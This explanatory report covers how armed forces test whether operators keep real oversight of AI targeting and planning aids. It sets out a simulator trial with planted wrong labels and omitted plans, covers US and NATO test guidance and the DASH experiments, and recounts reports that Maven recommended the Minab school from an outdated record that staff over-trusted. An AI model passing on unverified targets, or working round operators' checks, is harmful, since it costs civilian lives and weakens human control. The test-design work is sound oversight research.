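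Germany is meanwhile building a national system, the Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus. *Combat Cloud* (Dumont, 2026), a polemical analysis written on the eve of the summit, argued that Berlin had already chosen this project over a joint cloud and said that a defence ministry official had presented it as the successor to FCAS. Hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (4 November 2026) reported that the German AI company Helsing had given the procurement office the source code of the project's core operating system. Access to the code lets the state's engineers inspect, for example, whether an attack can proceed without a person's approval, but it does not make a neural network running on the system any easier to understand.

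### The working group and the demonstrator since 2023

Airbus and FKIE founded the working group in September 2019. FCAS Forum's *The responsible use of new technologies in a Future Combat Air System* lists a novelist, a theologian, security researchers, a Foreign Office official and several Airbus managers among the group's experts. The latest minutes on the group's website are from March 2023. Nobody appears to have announced the group's end, but it has shown no public sign of activity since the joint fighter project ended.

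Fraunhofer's *Future Combat Air System*, an older web page, describes the group and its goal of "ethical and legal compliance by design". A newer page, Fraunhofer's *Future Air Combat Technologies (FACT)*, keeps this goal and includes the question of how human responsibility can remain guaranteed "at all times", but doesn't mention FCAS, the group or the demonstrator. The older page calls the participation of society as a whole crucial and lists political foundations and think tanks. The newer one lists research institutions, government agencies and "other partners". If that reflects the actual membership, the critics whom designers should consult under the IEEE standard no longer take part.

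Version 2.0 is the last version of the demonstrator on record, and there is no sign that FKIE built the proposed extension. The simulator is still relevant after the end of the joint fighter, because nothing in it depends on which jet follows the drone. Airbus expects upgraded Eurofighters to fly with uncrewed aircraft from the early 2030s, so operators may face a situation like the one with the four trucks well before 2040.

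## How compliance is tested with people and simulations

The demonstrator records whether a user confirms, rejects or refers a detection. This record does not show what the user knew, whether they would have rejected wrong advice, or which plans they did not think of. Testers can answer some of these questions in an afternoon by reading the software's settings, while others require dozens of trained operators and a simulator. It makes sense to start by checking the settings, so that testers can find basic faults, such as a reject button that does nothing, before they bring in operators.

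### From inspection to monitoring in service

The table lists the tests from cheapest to most expensive and shows what each can and cannot establish about the three parts of the requirement.

| Test | Information | Decision authority | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection of screens, settings and logs | Whether the evidence is there, but not whether anyone understands it | Who can reverse a rejection, but not whether anyone dares to reject | Whether excluded plans are accessible, but not which plans the software never generated |
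| Software tests | How quickly and accurately the evidence appears, but not whether anyone uses it | Whether a refusal takes effect, but not whether anyone refuses at the right time | How often the software finds a known feasible plan, but not whether people notice when it doesn't |
| Simulation with operators | What operators know at a given moment, but not what they would know in combat | How often they refuse wrong advice, but only under simulated pressure | Whether they find an option the software left out, but only in prepared cases |
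| Staff exercises | Whether information reaches the person who decides, but not how often it fails to | What happens when a superior disagrees, but only in a few cases | Whether staff can develop their own plan in time, but not how often they would |
| Monitoring in service | Which evidence people open, but not what they learn from it | How often people reject advice, but often not whether they were right | Which options were on the screen, but not which ones nobody thought of |

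Software tests can measure how often a system leaves out useful options. Suppose staff officers prepare 200 planning problems and agree on a feasible plan for each. If the software shows that plan, or one with the same outcome, in only 170 cases, it omits a useful option 15 percent of the time. For tests of the model itself, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent set of data that developers never see, including examples unlike those used in training.

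A system can do well in software tests and still do poorly when people use it. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, notes that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. For example, operators may stop checking a classifier once it is nearly always right.

A staff exercise includes the superiors, lawyers and shift changes that a single-operator simulator lacks. It might reveal, for example, that the night shift never learned of the day shift's doubts about a sensor. But a week-long exercise may involve only three or four major decisions, each in different circumstances, so testers cannot estimate how often such a problem occurs.

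Monitoring real missions can reveal blind acceptance, even though people often never learn whether an identification was right. If tests have shown that 10 percent of the software's recommendations are wrong, about 50 of the last 500 were probably wrong. If operators rejected only one of those 500, they must have accepted about 49 wrong ones, although nobody can tell which.

### A trial with 24 operators

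Suppose an air force wants to test the drone operator's system with people. It recruits 24 operators who will use the system in service and trains them until each can open every kind of evidence without help. Otherwise the trial would mostly measure how well they know the menus. The testers should not work for the supplier. The numbers are again illustrative.

Every participant flies four simulated missions, two with the AI and two without, with one of each pair at a slow tempo and the other at a fast tempo. Each mission has 20 objects to identify, which appear every two minutes at the slow tempo and every 40 seconds at the fast one. Without the AI, participants have the same video, map and radio reports, but no boxes, percentages or suggested plans. Each mission takes place in a different valley. The testers vary the order of the missions and rotate the valleys so that six participants fly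 in each valley under each combination of AI and tempo.

In the missions with AI, the software labels each object as an SA-22 or as harmless. Fifteen labels are right, and the testers planted errors in the other five: three civilian trucks labelled as launchers and two launchers labelled as harmless. The evidence must contain a clue to each error, such as a radar contact too old to belong to the truck in the picture. To check this, the testers give experienced analysts the material and unlimited time. An error the analysts cannot find is useless for the trial, because participants could catch it only by luck.

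Partway through each mission, a sensor stops covering the eastern slope. The map marks the slope as unsearched, but no alarm sounds. A participant who believes the slope is empty has misunderstood the situation, even if every label on the screen is correct.

Near the end, the participant acts as commander and decides what the jets should do. The software suggests two plans and leaves out a third that is lawful, feasible and clearly better. In one valley, the missing plan is to refuel the jets from a tanker shown nearby on the map while the drone takes another look at the trucks. The missing plan has to be different in each valley, because otherwise participants would know what to look for after their first mission. In the missions without AI, participants have to come up with all the plans themselves.

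| Part | Main outcome | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Share of questions about the situation that participants answer correctly, including which slope is unsearched | At most 5 percentage points lower with AI than without, at either tempo |
| Decision authority | Share of wrong labels that participants refuse to accept | At least 80 percent at either tempo |
| Options | Share of missions in which participants name the missing plan before it lapses | At least as high with AI as without |

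Testers have to set the pass marks before the first flight, or they could later choose whichever result looks best. They should also interview participants after each mission to find out whether those who didn't use the tanker had thought of it. The tanker counts as an option only for participants who thought of it, even if they decided against it.

Some participants see each object with the AI and others see it without, so the testers can isolate the effect of wrong labels. If participants misidentify the objects the AI mislabels 20 percent of the time without AI and 40 percent with it, the wrong labels account for about half of the mistakes made with AI.

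*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports a trial with a similar design, funded by the simulator company CAE USA. The 28 participants, half of them military pilots, sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four drones against air defences. The tablet showed a confidence score for each possible target, and participants were to treat scores above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack. Some of the scores were misleading, but participants could check the data from individual drones. To increase the workload, two of the four missions included fishing boats that turned hostile.

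The busy missions also had better advice. Seven of the ten recommendations in the two busy missions were right, compared with at most three of ten in the two quiet ones. Any difference between busy and quiet missions could therefore come from the quality of the advice. The trial with 24 operators avoids this problem by planting five errors at both tempos.

Scielzo and Lin also told participants after each decision whether they had been right. In a real mission, it may be days before anyone inspects the burnt-out truck, so the air force should withhold this feedback until the end. The accuracy of the first few recommendations shaped participants' trust for the rest of the mission, so the air force should plant some errors early and others late.

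### Measuring awareness, workload, trust and neglect

Testers can measure what participants know with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the American engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. They stop the simulation at a random moment, blank the screens and ask what is there, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the valley, they might ask which trucks two sensors have confirmed, which slope nobody has searched and which plan will lapse first. If each question has four possible answers, someone who knows nothing will still get about 25 percent right by guessing.

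SAGAT measures what people remember, but the requirement also covers what they can look up. An operator does not need to memorise the age of every radar contact if it is one click away. Testers should therefore ask some questions with the screens on and time the answers. If finding a contact's age takes 30 seconds and a new truck appears every 40 seconds, the information is available but the operator has little time to use it.

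The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures how hard the work feels. After each mission, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did, usually from 0 to 100. Higher numbers mean a greater burden, so a high performance rating means the participant thinks they did badly. For example, an operator might rate mental demand at 80, physical demand at 10, time pressure at 90, effort at 70, frustration at 50 and performance at 40. The unweighted average is 57, which seems moderate even though the operator felt extremely rushed.

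In another version, participants compare the six factors in 15 pairs and choose which factor in each pair contributed more to the workload. Each factor's weight is the number of times they choose it. If this operator's weights are five for time pressure, four for mental demand, three for effort, two for performance, one for frustration and zero for physical demand, the score rises to 74. The testers need to choose a version in advance and also report the separate ratings.

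Trust ratings are useful mainly when compared with behaviour. Scielzo and Lin asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 5 during the mission and found no significant relationship between these ratings and how often participants followed recommendations. An operator may report little trust and still accept 40 percent of the wrong labels, perhaps because he or she has no time to check them. In that case the remedy is a slower tempo or more reviewers. If the operator reports high trust and accepts the same errors, training or a better display of uncertainty might help.

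Neglect tolerance is how long a system can safely operate without human attention. In a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, Miller and Freedman present it as a measure for responsible delegation. To measure it, testers could keep the operator busy on the radio and record how long the situation picture stays accurate enough to use. If the software loses track of a truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour, the truck's map position can be off by 100 metres after about seven seconds. If the truck is parked, the picture may stay accurate for many minutes.

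Neglect tolerance also gives a rough limit on how many drones one person can supervise:

number of drones = 1 + neglect tolerance / time each drone needs

If a drone can go 90 seconds without attention and then needs 30 seconds of it, one operator can supervise four drones. But if 90 seconds is an average and one drone in ten needs help after 30 seconds, a safety requirement should use the shorter time, which reduces the number to two.

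### Analysing reliance on the advice

With 24 participants and two AI missions each, the trial produces 720 correct labels and 240 wrong ones. If participants accept 684 of the correct labels (95 percent) and 96 of the wrong ones (40 percent), they have refused only 60 percent of the wrong labels and missed the pass mark of 80 percent.

That percentage does not show whether participants cannot distinguish good advice from bad, or are simply too willing to accept it. Signal detection theory separates the two. If H is the share of correct advice that participants accept and F is the share of wrong advice they accept, sensitivity d′ and bias c are

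d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. Here z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so

d′ = 1.645 + 0.253 ≈ 1.9

c = −½ × (1.645 − 0.253) ≈ −0.7.

A sensitivity of zero would mean that participants accepted wrong advice as often as correct advice. A value of 1.9 means they distinguished the two fairly well, and the negative bias means they leaned towards accepting advice. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would accept about 83 percent of correct advice and 17 percent of wrong advice.

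This distinction matters when the air force tries to improve the display. Suppose a new warning reduces acceptance of wrong advice to 10 percent, but also reduces acceptance of correct advice to 70 percent. Sensitivity is then 1.8 and bias is +0.4. The warning has made participants more cautious, but no better at distinguishing good advice from bad. A clearer view of the evidence might increase sensitivity.

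A tendency to accept advice isn't always a fault. Three quarters of the labels in the trial are right, so participants who doubt them all equally would make unnecessary mistakes. If both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best bias would be

c = ln(5/15) / 1.9 ≈ −0.6,

close to what the participants showed. But if accepting a wrong label is ten times as harmful as refusing a correct one, the ratio in the formula becomes 50/15 and the best bias is about +0.6. At that level, participants would accept only 62 percent of correct labels and 6 percent of wrong ones. The testers therefore cannot judge the bias until someone has decided how much worse one mistake is than the other. In practice they would also separate the two kinds of wrong label, because attacking a civilian truck and missing a launcher do different kinds of harm.

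The formulas assume the strength of the evidence follows two normal distributions with the same spread. Testers should calculate the values for each participant as well as for the group, since an average can hide one person who accepts everything. Each participant sees only ten wrong labels, so the individual values will be rough.

### What 59 trials without a failure can show

Some mistakes are so serious that testers hope to see none, such as approving an attack on a vehicle that the display marks as an ambulance. Suppose participants face this situation 59 times and never approve the attack. If the true failure rate were 5 percent, the chance of such a result would be

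0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 5 percent, but they cannot conclude that it is zero. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 percent would take the roughly 300 trials calculated earlier for the stop command.

The calculation requires the trials to be independent, which they are not if one operator does all 59. Suppose nine operators in ten never make the mistake and the tenth makes it half the time, so that the average failure rate is 5 percent. If the testers pick one operator at random, they have a 90 percent chance of picking someone who never makes the mistake and seeing 59 trials without a failure. With 59 different operators doing one trial each, the chance of seeing no failure is 5 percent.

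Using several operators helps, but repeated trials still count for less than new people. A common approximation divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of trials per operator and r is the correlation between results from the same operator. With 12 operators, five trials each and a correlation of 0.3, the 60 trials are worth about 27 independent ones. If none fails, the testers can claim only a failure rate below about 11 percent.

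Trials can also depend on each other when they share a scenario. If 59 operators all see the same ambulance on the same road, the result may depend on how clearly that ambulance stands out. Testers need to vary the vehicles, weather and display errors as well as the people. A small air force may not have 59 trained operators for a new system, and would then have to accept a weaker claim or add safeguards.

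### Stress, fatigue and command pressure

Simulators can reproduce time pressure and a heavy workload, but testers have to check that a given simulation does. Scielzo and Lin suspect that the hostile boats in their simulation did not burden participants enough. Only one of the two busy missions produced significantly higher workload ratings.

Testers could also study real fatigue by running some missions at the end of a night shift and comparing the results with the same people's results after a night's sleep. But this would not reproduce the third week of a campaign, when operators may have slept badly for days and lost colleagues.

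To simulate command pressure, a senior officer could call during the mission, say that the jets are four minutes away, and demand that the participant confirm the third truck. The officer should be a real superior whom participants might work under again, because refusing an actor carries no risk. If participants reject 80 percent of wrong labels without the call but only 50 percent with it, their decision authority is weak in practice, even though the reject button works.

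Simulation cannot reproduce the fear of dying or the knowledge that somebody will die because of a decision. Either could make people more careful or less able to think. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that its methods assume predictable human responses, and that this assumption may not hold in stressful environments. Passing a simulator test is therefore weaker evidence than failing one, because operators who miss an error in a quiet room after a week of preparation will probably miss it in combat too, but those who catch it may still miss it under fire.

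Heart rate and other physical signs may help testers compare the stress of an exercise with that of real missions. The Department of Defense's test manual calls for physiological measurements of operators. But Scielzo and Lin lost much of their physiological data, partly because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless signal from the wristbands. They could use heart data only from the pilots.

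### Official guidance on tests with people

The United States has several official texts on testing military AI with its users. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020) called for "actual operators performing end-to-end scenarios in a controlled environment" during development. The 2024 manual covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works in realistic conditions. It requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict and interpret what the system does and recognise unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. These demands cover much of the information requirement and part of decision authority.

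The manual also lists workload, but defines it as how much work the system can handle rather than how hard the operator has to work. It does not require testers to check whether users can find an option that the software has left out.

The 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends different tests depending on the person's role. For a human in the loop, testers should focus on whether the interface communicates recommendations well enough for the person to make an informed decision. For a human on the loop, they should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds effectively. The guidebook also recommends measuring how well people perceive a situation, understand it and anticipate what comes next, the same three levels that SAGAT covers. But according to the guidebook, the Pentagon's measures of how people and autonomous systems work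 together are not yet mature.

These texts do not cover planning assistants based on language models. The manual excludes generative AI until test procedures mature, so it covers a classifier that labels trucks but not a chatbot that suggests what to do about them. The guidebook on autonomous systems excludes decision aids that do not physically act. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions.

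New rules may close this gap. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until early September to update its directive on autonomous weapons. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI. Officials review the methods before any publication, and parts may be secret. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A planning tool that shows only one plan could meet this definition, because the commander can watch the tool and stop it.

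The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* points out that the memorandum requires rigorous testing, unlike earlier guidance from the same administration. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that it neither makes any office responsible for this testing nor funds it. Their reading seems more convincing, because a trial with operators needs staff and simulators.

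Staff to oversee responsible AI are already scarce at the Pentagon. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the auditors of the US Congress, counts 378 reported AI uses across the Pentagon in February. That month, the office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The individual services do much of the work themselves, but three people could do little to check it. In November, the Pentagon's central AI office, which is in charge of responsible AI, became the Super Intelligence Office, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

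The British and NATO standards are much less specific than the American manual about what to evaluate. The UK's Joint Service Publication 936 requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of the three sets a pass mark, such as how many wrong labels an operator may accept, so whoever runs the trial with 24 operators would have to justify the figure of 80 percent. NATO's AI strategy, revised in July 2024, also aims for a testing network across the alliance, which could help members share simulators and operators.

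### Why an update calls for a new test

Suppose the air force replays the same 1,000 recordings with the old and new versions of its classifier. Each version makes 50 mistakes, so accuracy stays at 95 percent, but the new version corrects 30 of the old mistakes and makes 30 new ones. Operators have learned to check trucks under tarpaulins, where the old version often failed, and may overlook the new errors on muddy roads. They may therefore be worse at catching the classifier's mistakes even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

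The 2024 manual requires a plan for monitoring the system and identifying changes that may require more tests. The 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns that frequent changes make it harder to generalise from any one test. GAO has recommended that weapon-test policy require repeated testing and continuing input from users.

In its January strategy, the Pentagon said it wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release (Department of War, 2026), which leaves little time for this trial. If each of the 24 operators needs a day of training and a day of missions, two simulators would be busy for 24 working days, or nearly five weeks. The trial would miss the deadline even if it began on the day of release.

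Kane and Chaudhry report that the number of companies cleared to provide AI models on the Pentagon's most secret networks rose from one to eight in May 2026, without a matching increase in testing capacity. If each company updated its model every two months, the air force would need 48 trials a year to test every update, but two simulators could manage about ten.

The strategy lists testing among the areas where the Pentagon must remove "blockers", and argues that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". It also calls for continuous field experiments, with operator feedback within days. Such feedback can reveal awkward menus and obvious mistakes faster than a formal trial. But operators cannot report a wrong label they never noticed, or a plan that never appeared on their screen. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushed testing may slow adoption, because operators learn to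 distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then work around it.

A full trial after every update is unrealistic, so the air force should match the test to the change. It can automatically replay recordings through each new version and list every label that changes. If new kinds of errors appear, a smaller group of operators can fly missions built around them. A new screen layout, ranking method or planning tool would require the full trial, because any of these can change what people know or which options they consider.

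Until the tests are complete, operators can keep using the old version. The manual already requires testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version if a fielded system causes problems. For this to work, the air force has to keep the old version running and make sure operators remember its weaknesses.

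## What trials and wartime use have shown

Nobody appears to have published a trial that tests all three parts of the requirement on trained operators. Researchers have mostly measured whether people follow wrong advice, and the US Air Force has mostly measured how fast software produces plans. Wars put commanders under pressures that no simulator can reproduce, but armed forces keep most of the wartime evidence secret.

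### Cadets and wrong advice

The most relevant recent experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

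The researchers looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to work out the answer. Cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 percent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). These totals include rounds in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, about 8 percent of cadets and 18 percent of the public followed it. By these estimates, both groups would meet an air force's requirement that operators refuse at least 80 percent of wrong labels, as in the earlier example, though the public would do so narrowly.

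The comparison probably makes the cadets look better than they are. In the practice rounds, they were right 77 percent of the time, while the public scored 52 percent, about what guessing would produce. Some of the public may not have understood the task or tried very hard. The difference in automation bias remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but those scores came from only five rounds, which limits how reliable the adjustment is. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar.

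Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of rounds and the public in 45 percent. They conclude that people distrusted good advice more often than they trusted bad advice. The cadet figure probably overstates the distrust. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and about 44 percent of these, roughly 520, came with AI advice. The 516 rounds in the count are therefore nearly all the rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. Cadets who were wrong and had the AI confirm their mistake would count as resisting wrong advice, so the 8 percent rate for accepting wrong advice may be too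 low.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser came with a note about extensive testing as when it came with a note about unfinished testing. Members of the public responded almost the same way to both notes. Future officers seem to pay attention to information about testing, which is encouraging for displays that show how well testers have checked a confidence figure. But the note in the experiment had no connection with whether the advice was right, and cadets who rely on an accurate note will also rely on a misleading one.

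The cadets also had an easier task than the drone operator. They gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which the operator cannot do when a box marked "SA-22" is on the screen from the start. They could refuse advice without a superior objecting, and they had only two answers to choose from. The experiment measured only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they overlook something the software never mentions, which is the danger posed by a blind spot or a missing plan.

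### Older experiments and what changed

Horowitz and Kahn had published the results for the full public sample in 2024, covering 9,000 adults in the same nine countries who did the same task. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggested that more education about AI would protect officers.

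The 2026 comparison supports this only in part. West Point cadets knew more about AI and made fewer mistakes, but once the researchers controlled for cadet status, AI background no longer predicted mistakes. Something else about West Point may explain the difference, such as training in decisions under pressure, selective admission, or greater effort. A course on neural networks might not reduce mistakes in an air force.

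Holbrook and colleagues reported a much less encouraging result in 2024 from simulated decisions to kill. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave advice, and participants could change their decisions. They knew that the robot might be wrong, but not that its advice was random. When it disagreed with them, they usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

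The cadets' far better result is compatible with this one because the tasks differed. Holbrook's participants saw each image for less than a second, so when the robot's answer differed from theirs, they had only a faint memory to check it against. The cadets had easier pictures, which contained the features they needed to check the advice. If this explains the gap, giving people evidence they can check protects them more than warning them that the software makes mistakes. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two groups also differed in training.

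Experiments on explanations have produced similar results. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that designs work best when they prompt users to question an output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A heatmap may therefore help an operator who uses it to find the harpoon or the tarpaulin in the picture, but mislead one who takes the coloured patch as proof.

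Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. More accurate software can still reduce the total number of errors that operators accept. Suppose a classifier's wrong labels fall from 10 in 100 to 2 in 100, while the share of wrong labels that operators accept rises from 20 to 60 percent. The accepted errors then fall from 2 in 100 labels to 1.2. Even if operators stopped checking altogether, they would accept no more errors than before. But they would then add nothing to the software's judgement, and a fault affecting many labels at once could go unnoticed for a long time.

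### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has compared planning software with people in three experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the first, in April 2025, programmers spent two weeks building tools that staff officers then tried in simulated crises. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that, according to the Air Force, the tools made the staff's decisions seven times faster.

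In the U.S. Air Force's second DASH experiment, in August 2025, software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without it, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The U.S. Department of War says two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on a par with people's.

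At about 300 solutions per problem, a commander who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to look through them. The count also does not show how many of the solutions lead to different outcomes. In one case, 70 percent of the software's recommendations were valid, and the department believes that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, someone would have to find the 90 faulty solutions among the 300.

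The third experiment, in September 2025, compared tools from six companies with military personnel from the US, Canada and the UK. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) describes the problems, which included planning an air strike, redirecting aircraft whose base was damaged, and protecting a disabled navy ship. People typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 percent of these were "viable and tactically valid". According to the U.S. Air Force, the software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action met that standard.

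This difference in quality matters more for a commander's options than the difference in speed. If each plan's validity is independent of the others', three plans are all usable 91 percent of the time when they come from the best tool, but only 11 percent of the time when they come from the human planners.

However, this compares the best of six tools with ordinary human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, also listed several reasons for caution. The participants mostly knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data and systems, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Both people and software received about 20 pages of briefing documents. People forgot or misremembered parts of them, while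 the company behind the best tool had reformatted all of them so that its software could use them. A search function might have helped the human planners considerably.

Breaking Defense does not explain who judged the plans, by what criteria, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. Judges who knew could have been too lenient or too harsh. "Valid" is also a low standard, because a plan can be flyable and still serve the commander's intent worse than one the software never generated.

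The published results do not measure the range of options that people considered, with or without the tools. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, said that the AI "gave us a solid starting point to build from". The Air Force could test whether such a starting point also narrows the search for other plans by having half of the teams sketch their own plans before they see the software's, and then counting how many different outcomes each team discussed. According to Ohlund, none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The Air Force therefore still has time to run this test before staffs depend on the tools.

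### Maven in the campaign against Iran

The US military already had a less experimental system in service when the US and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a description of the system by Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven also suggested choices to commanders by identifying the unit best placed to strike a target and drafting courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

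Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, a US Army corps used Maven with 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, information reportedly reached senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days, and US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. A cell of 2,000 people is slow and expensive, but some of its members would know the area or remember an old photograph, so it has far more chances than a staff of 20 to notice that something is wrong.

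Language models were also used in this work, but reports differ on how. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude, which was built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a *New York Times* report carried by Oman Observer, states that Claude "does not directly create targets". *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents for Maven, which can itself suggest targets and help staff rank ways of attacking them. This may explain the disagreement, since a summary can influence which sites Maven suggests without the language model choosing any. No public record shows how much influence the summaries had.

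### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an air strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). It concluded that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that the strike amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. American officials did not respond to the mission's requests for information. The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*), though other counts are higher.

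The US has not formally accepted responsibility. But in May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June President Trump said nobody had done it on purpose.

Most accounts agree that the immediate cause was American databases that still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In March, officials told *The Washington Post*, whose report appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that the strike probably resulted from an intelligence error on the target list. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplies such data, and intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against newer images. Oman Observer notes that the agency had traditionally paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, and the site was supposedly a naval base.

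Evidence of the mistake was available. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) describes a satellite image from 1 December 2025 that shows the school walled off from the neighbouring military compound, with people in front of the building. Albergotti notes that a separate entrance was also visible and that Reuters found the school in a business directory. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report that The Decoder summarises, an American analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but their note went unseen because the military's systems did not exchange data.

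AI's role is less clear. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list over many years, and said that AI was mostly for unknown or moving targets. In October, Bloomberg gave a different account, summarised by EconoTimes. People involved in the military's internal review said that Maven used the outdated record and recommended the school, among other sites, for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

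The two accounts are compatible. People made the original error, software passed it on as a recommendation, and other people may then have trusted it more because it came from software. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others. Several news organisations and human rights researchers have confirmed that the school was visible, and several official sources have confirmed that the record was out of date. The claims about Maven's recommendation and the staff's overconfidence rest on unnamed people's accounts of a review that the Pentagon had not published by late October. There is no evidence that AI mistook the school for a military building in an image, or that it ordered the attack. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

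#### What the commanders could see, refuse and choose

The commanders had access to enough information within their organisation to avoid the strike, but it is unknown whether any of it was on their screens. The earlier example requirement, that a system show the image and the age of the data for each target, would have addressed this problem. If the first screen had shown when somebody last verified the site, the commanders would not have needed to ask. They might still have approved the attack, because there is some evidence that they knew the data were old.

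Three sources told CNN that messages had warned senior officers that the intelligence for the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). Two of the sources said commanders went ahead because they did not want to delay the target lists. Consortium News is openly hostile to the war, but here it repeats CNN's reporting. If the sources are right, showing the data's age more clearly would not have been enough. Stopping the commanders would have required a block on the target that only a new check or a named officer could lift.

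The commanders evidently had the formal power to refuse, but such a power is of little use when nobody whose job is to find grounds for refusal reviews the case. Former military officials told Albergotti that the site would have come off the list if someone had identified it as a school. The civilian-harm specialists, who might have objected, never assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts.

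The commanders also seem to have had alternatives. The building could not move, so they could have left it out of the first wave, requested a new image and attacked a day later. Losing surprise is a serious risk of delay, since ships can leave port and soldiers can disperse, but it applies much more to the compound than to a single building whose purpose nobody had recently checked. The latest decision time came from the first day's schedule, which people had set and could change. No public document shows whether anyone proposed leaving out the doubtful sites, or whether Maven offered such a plan.

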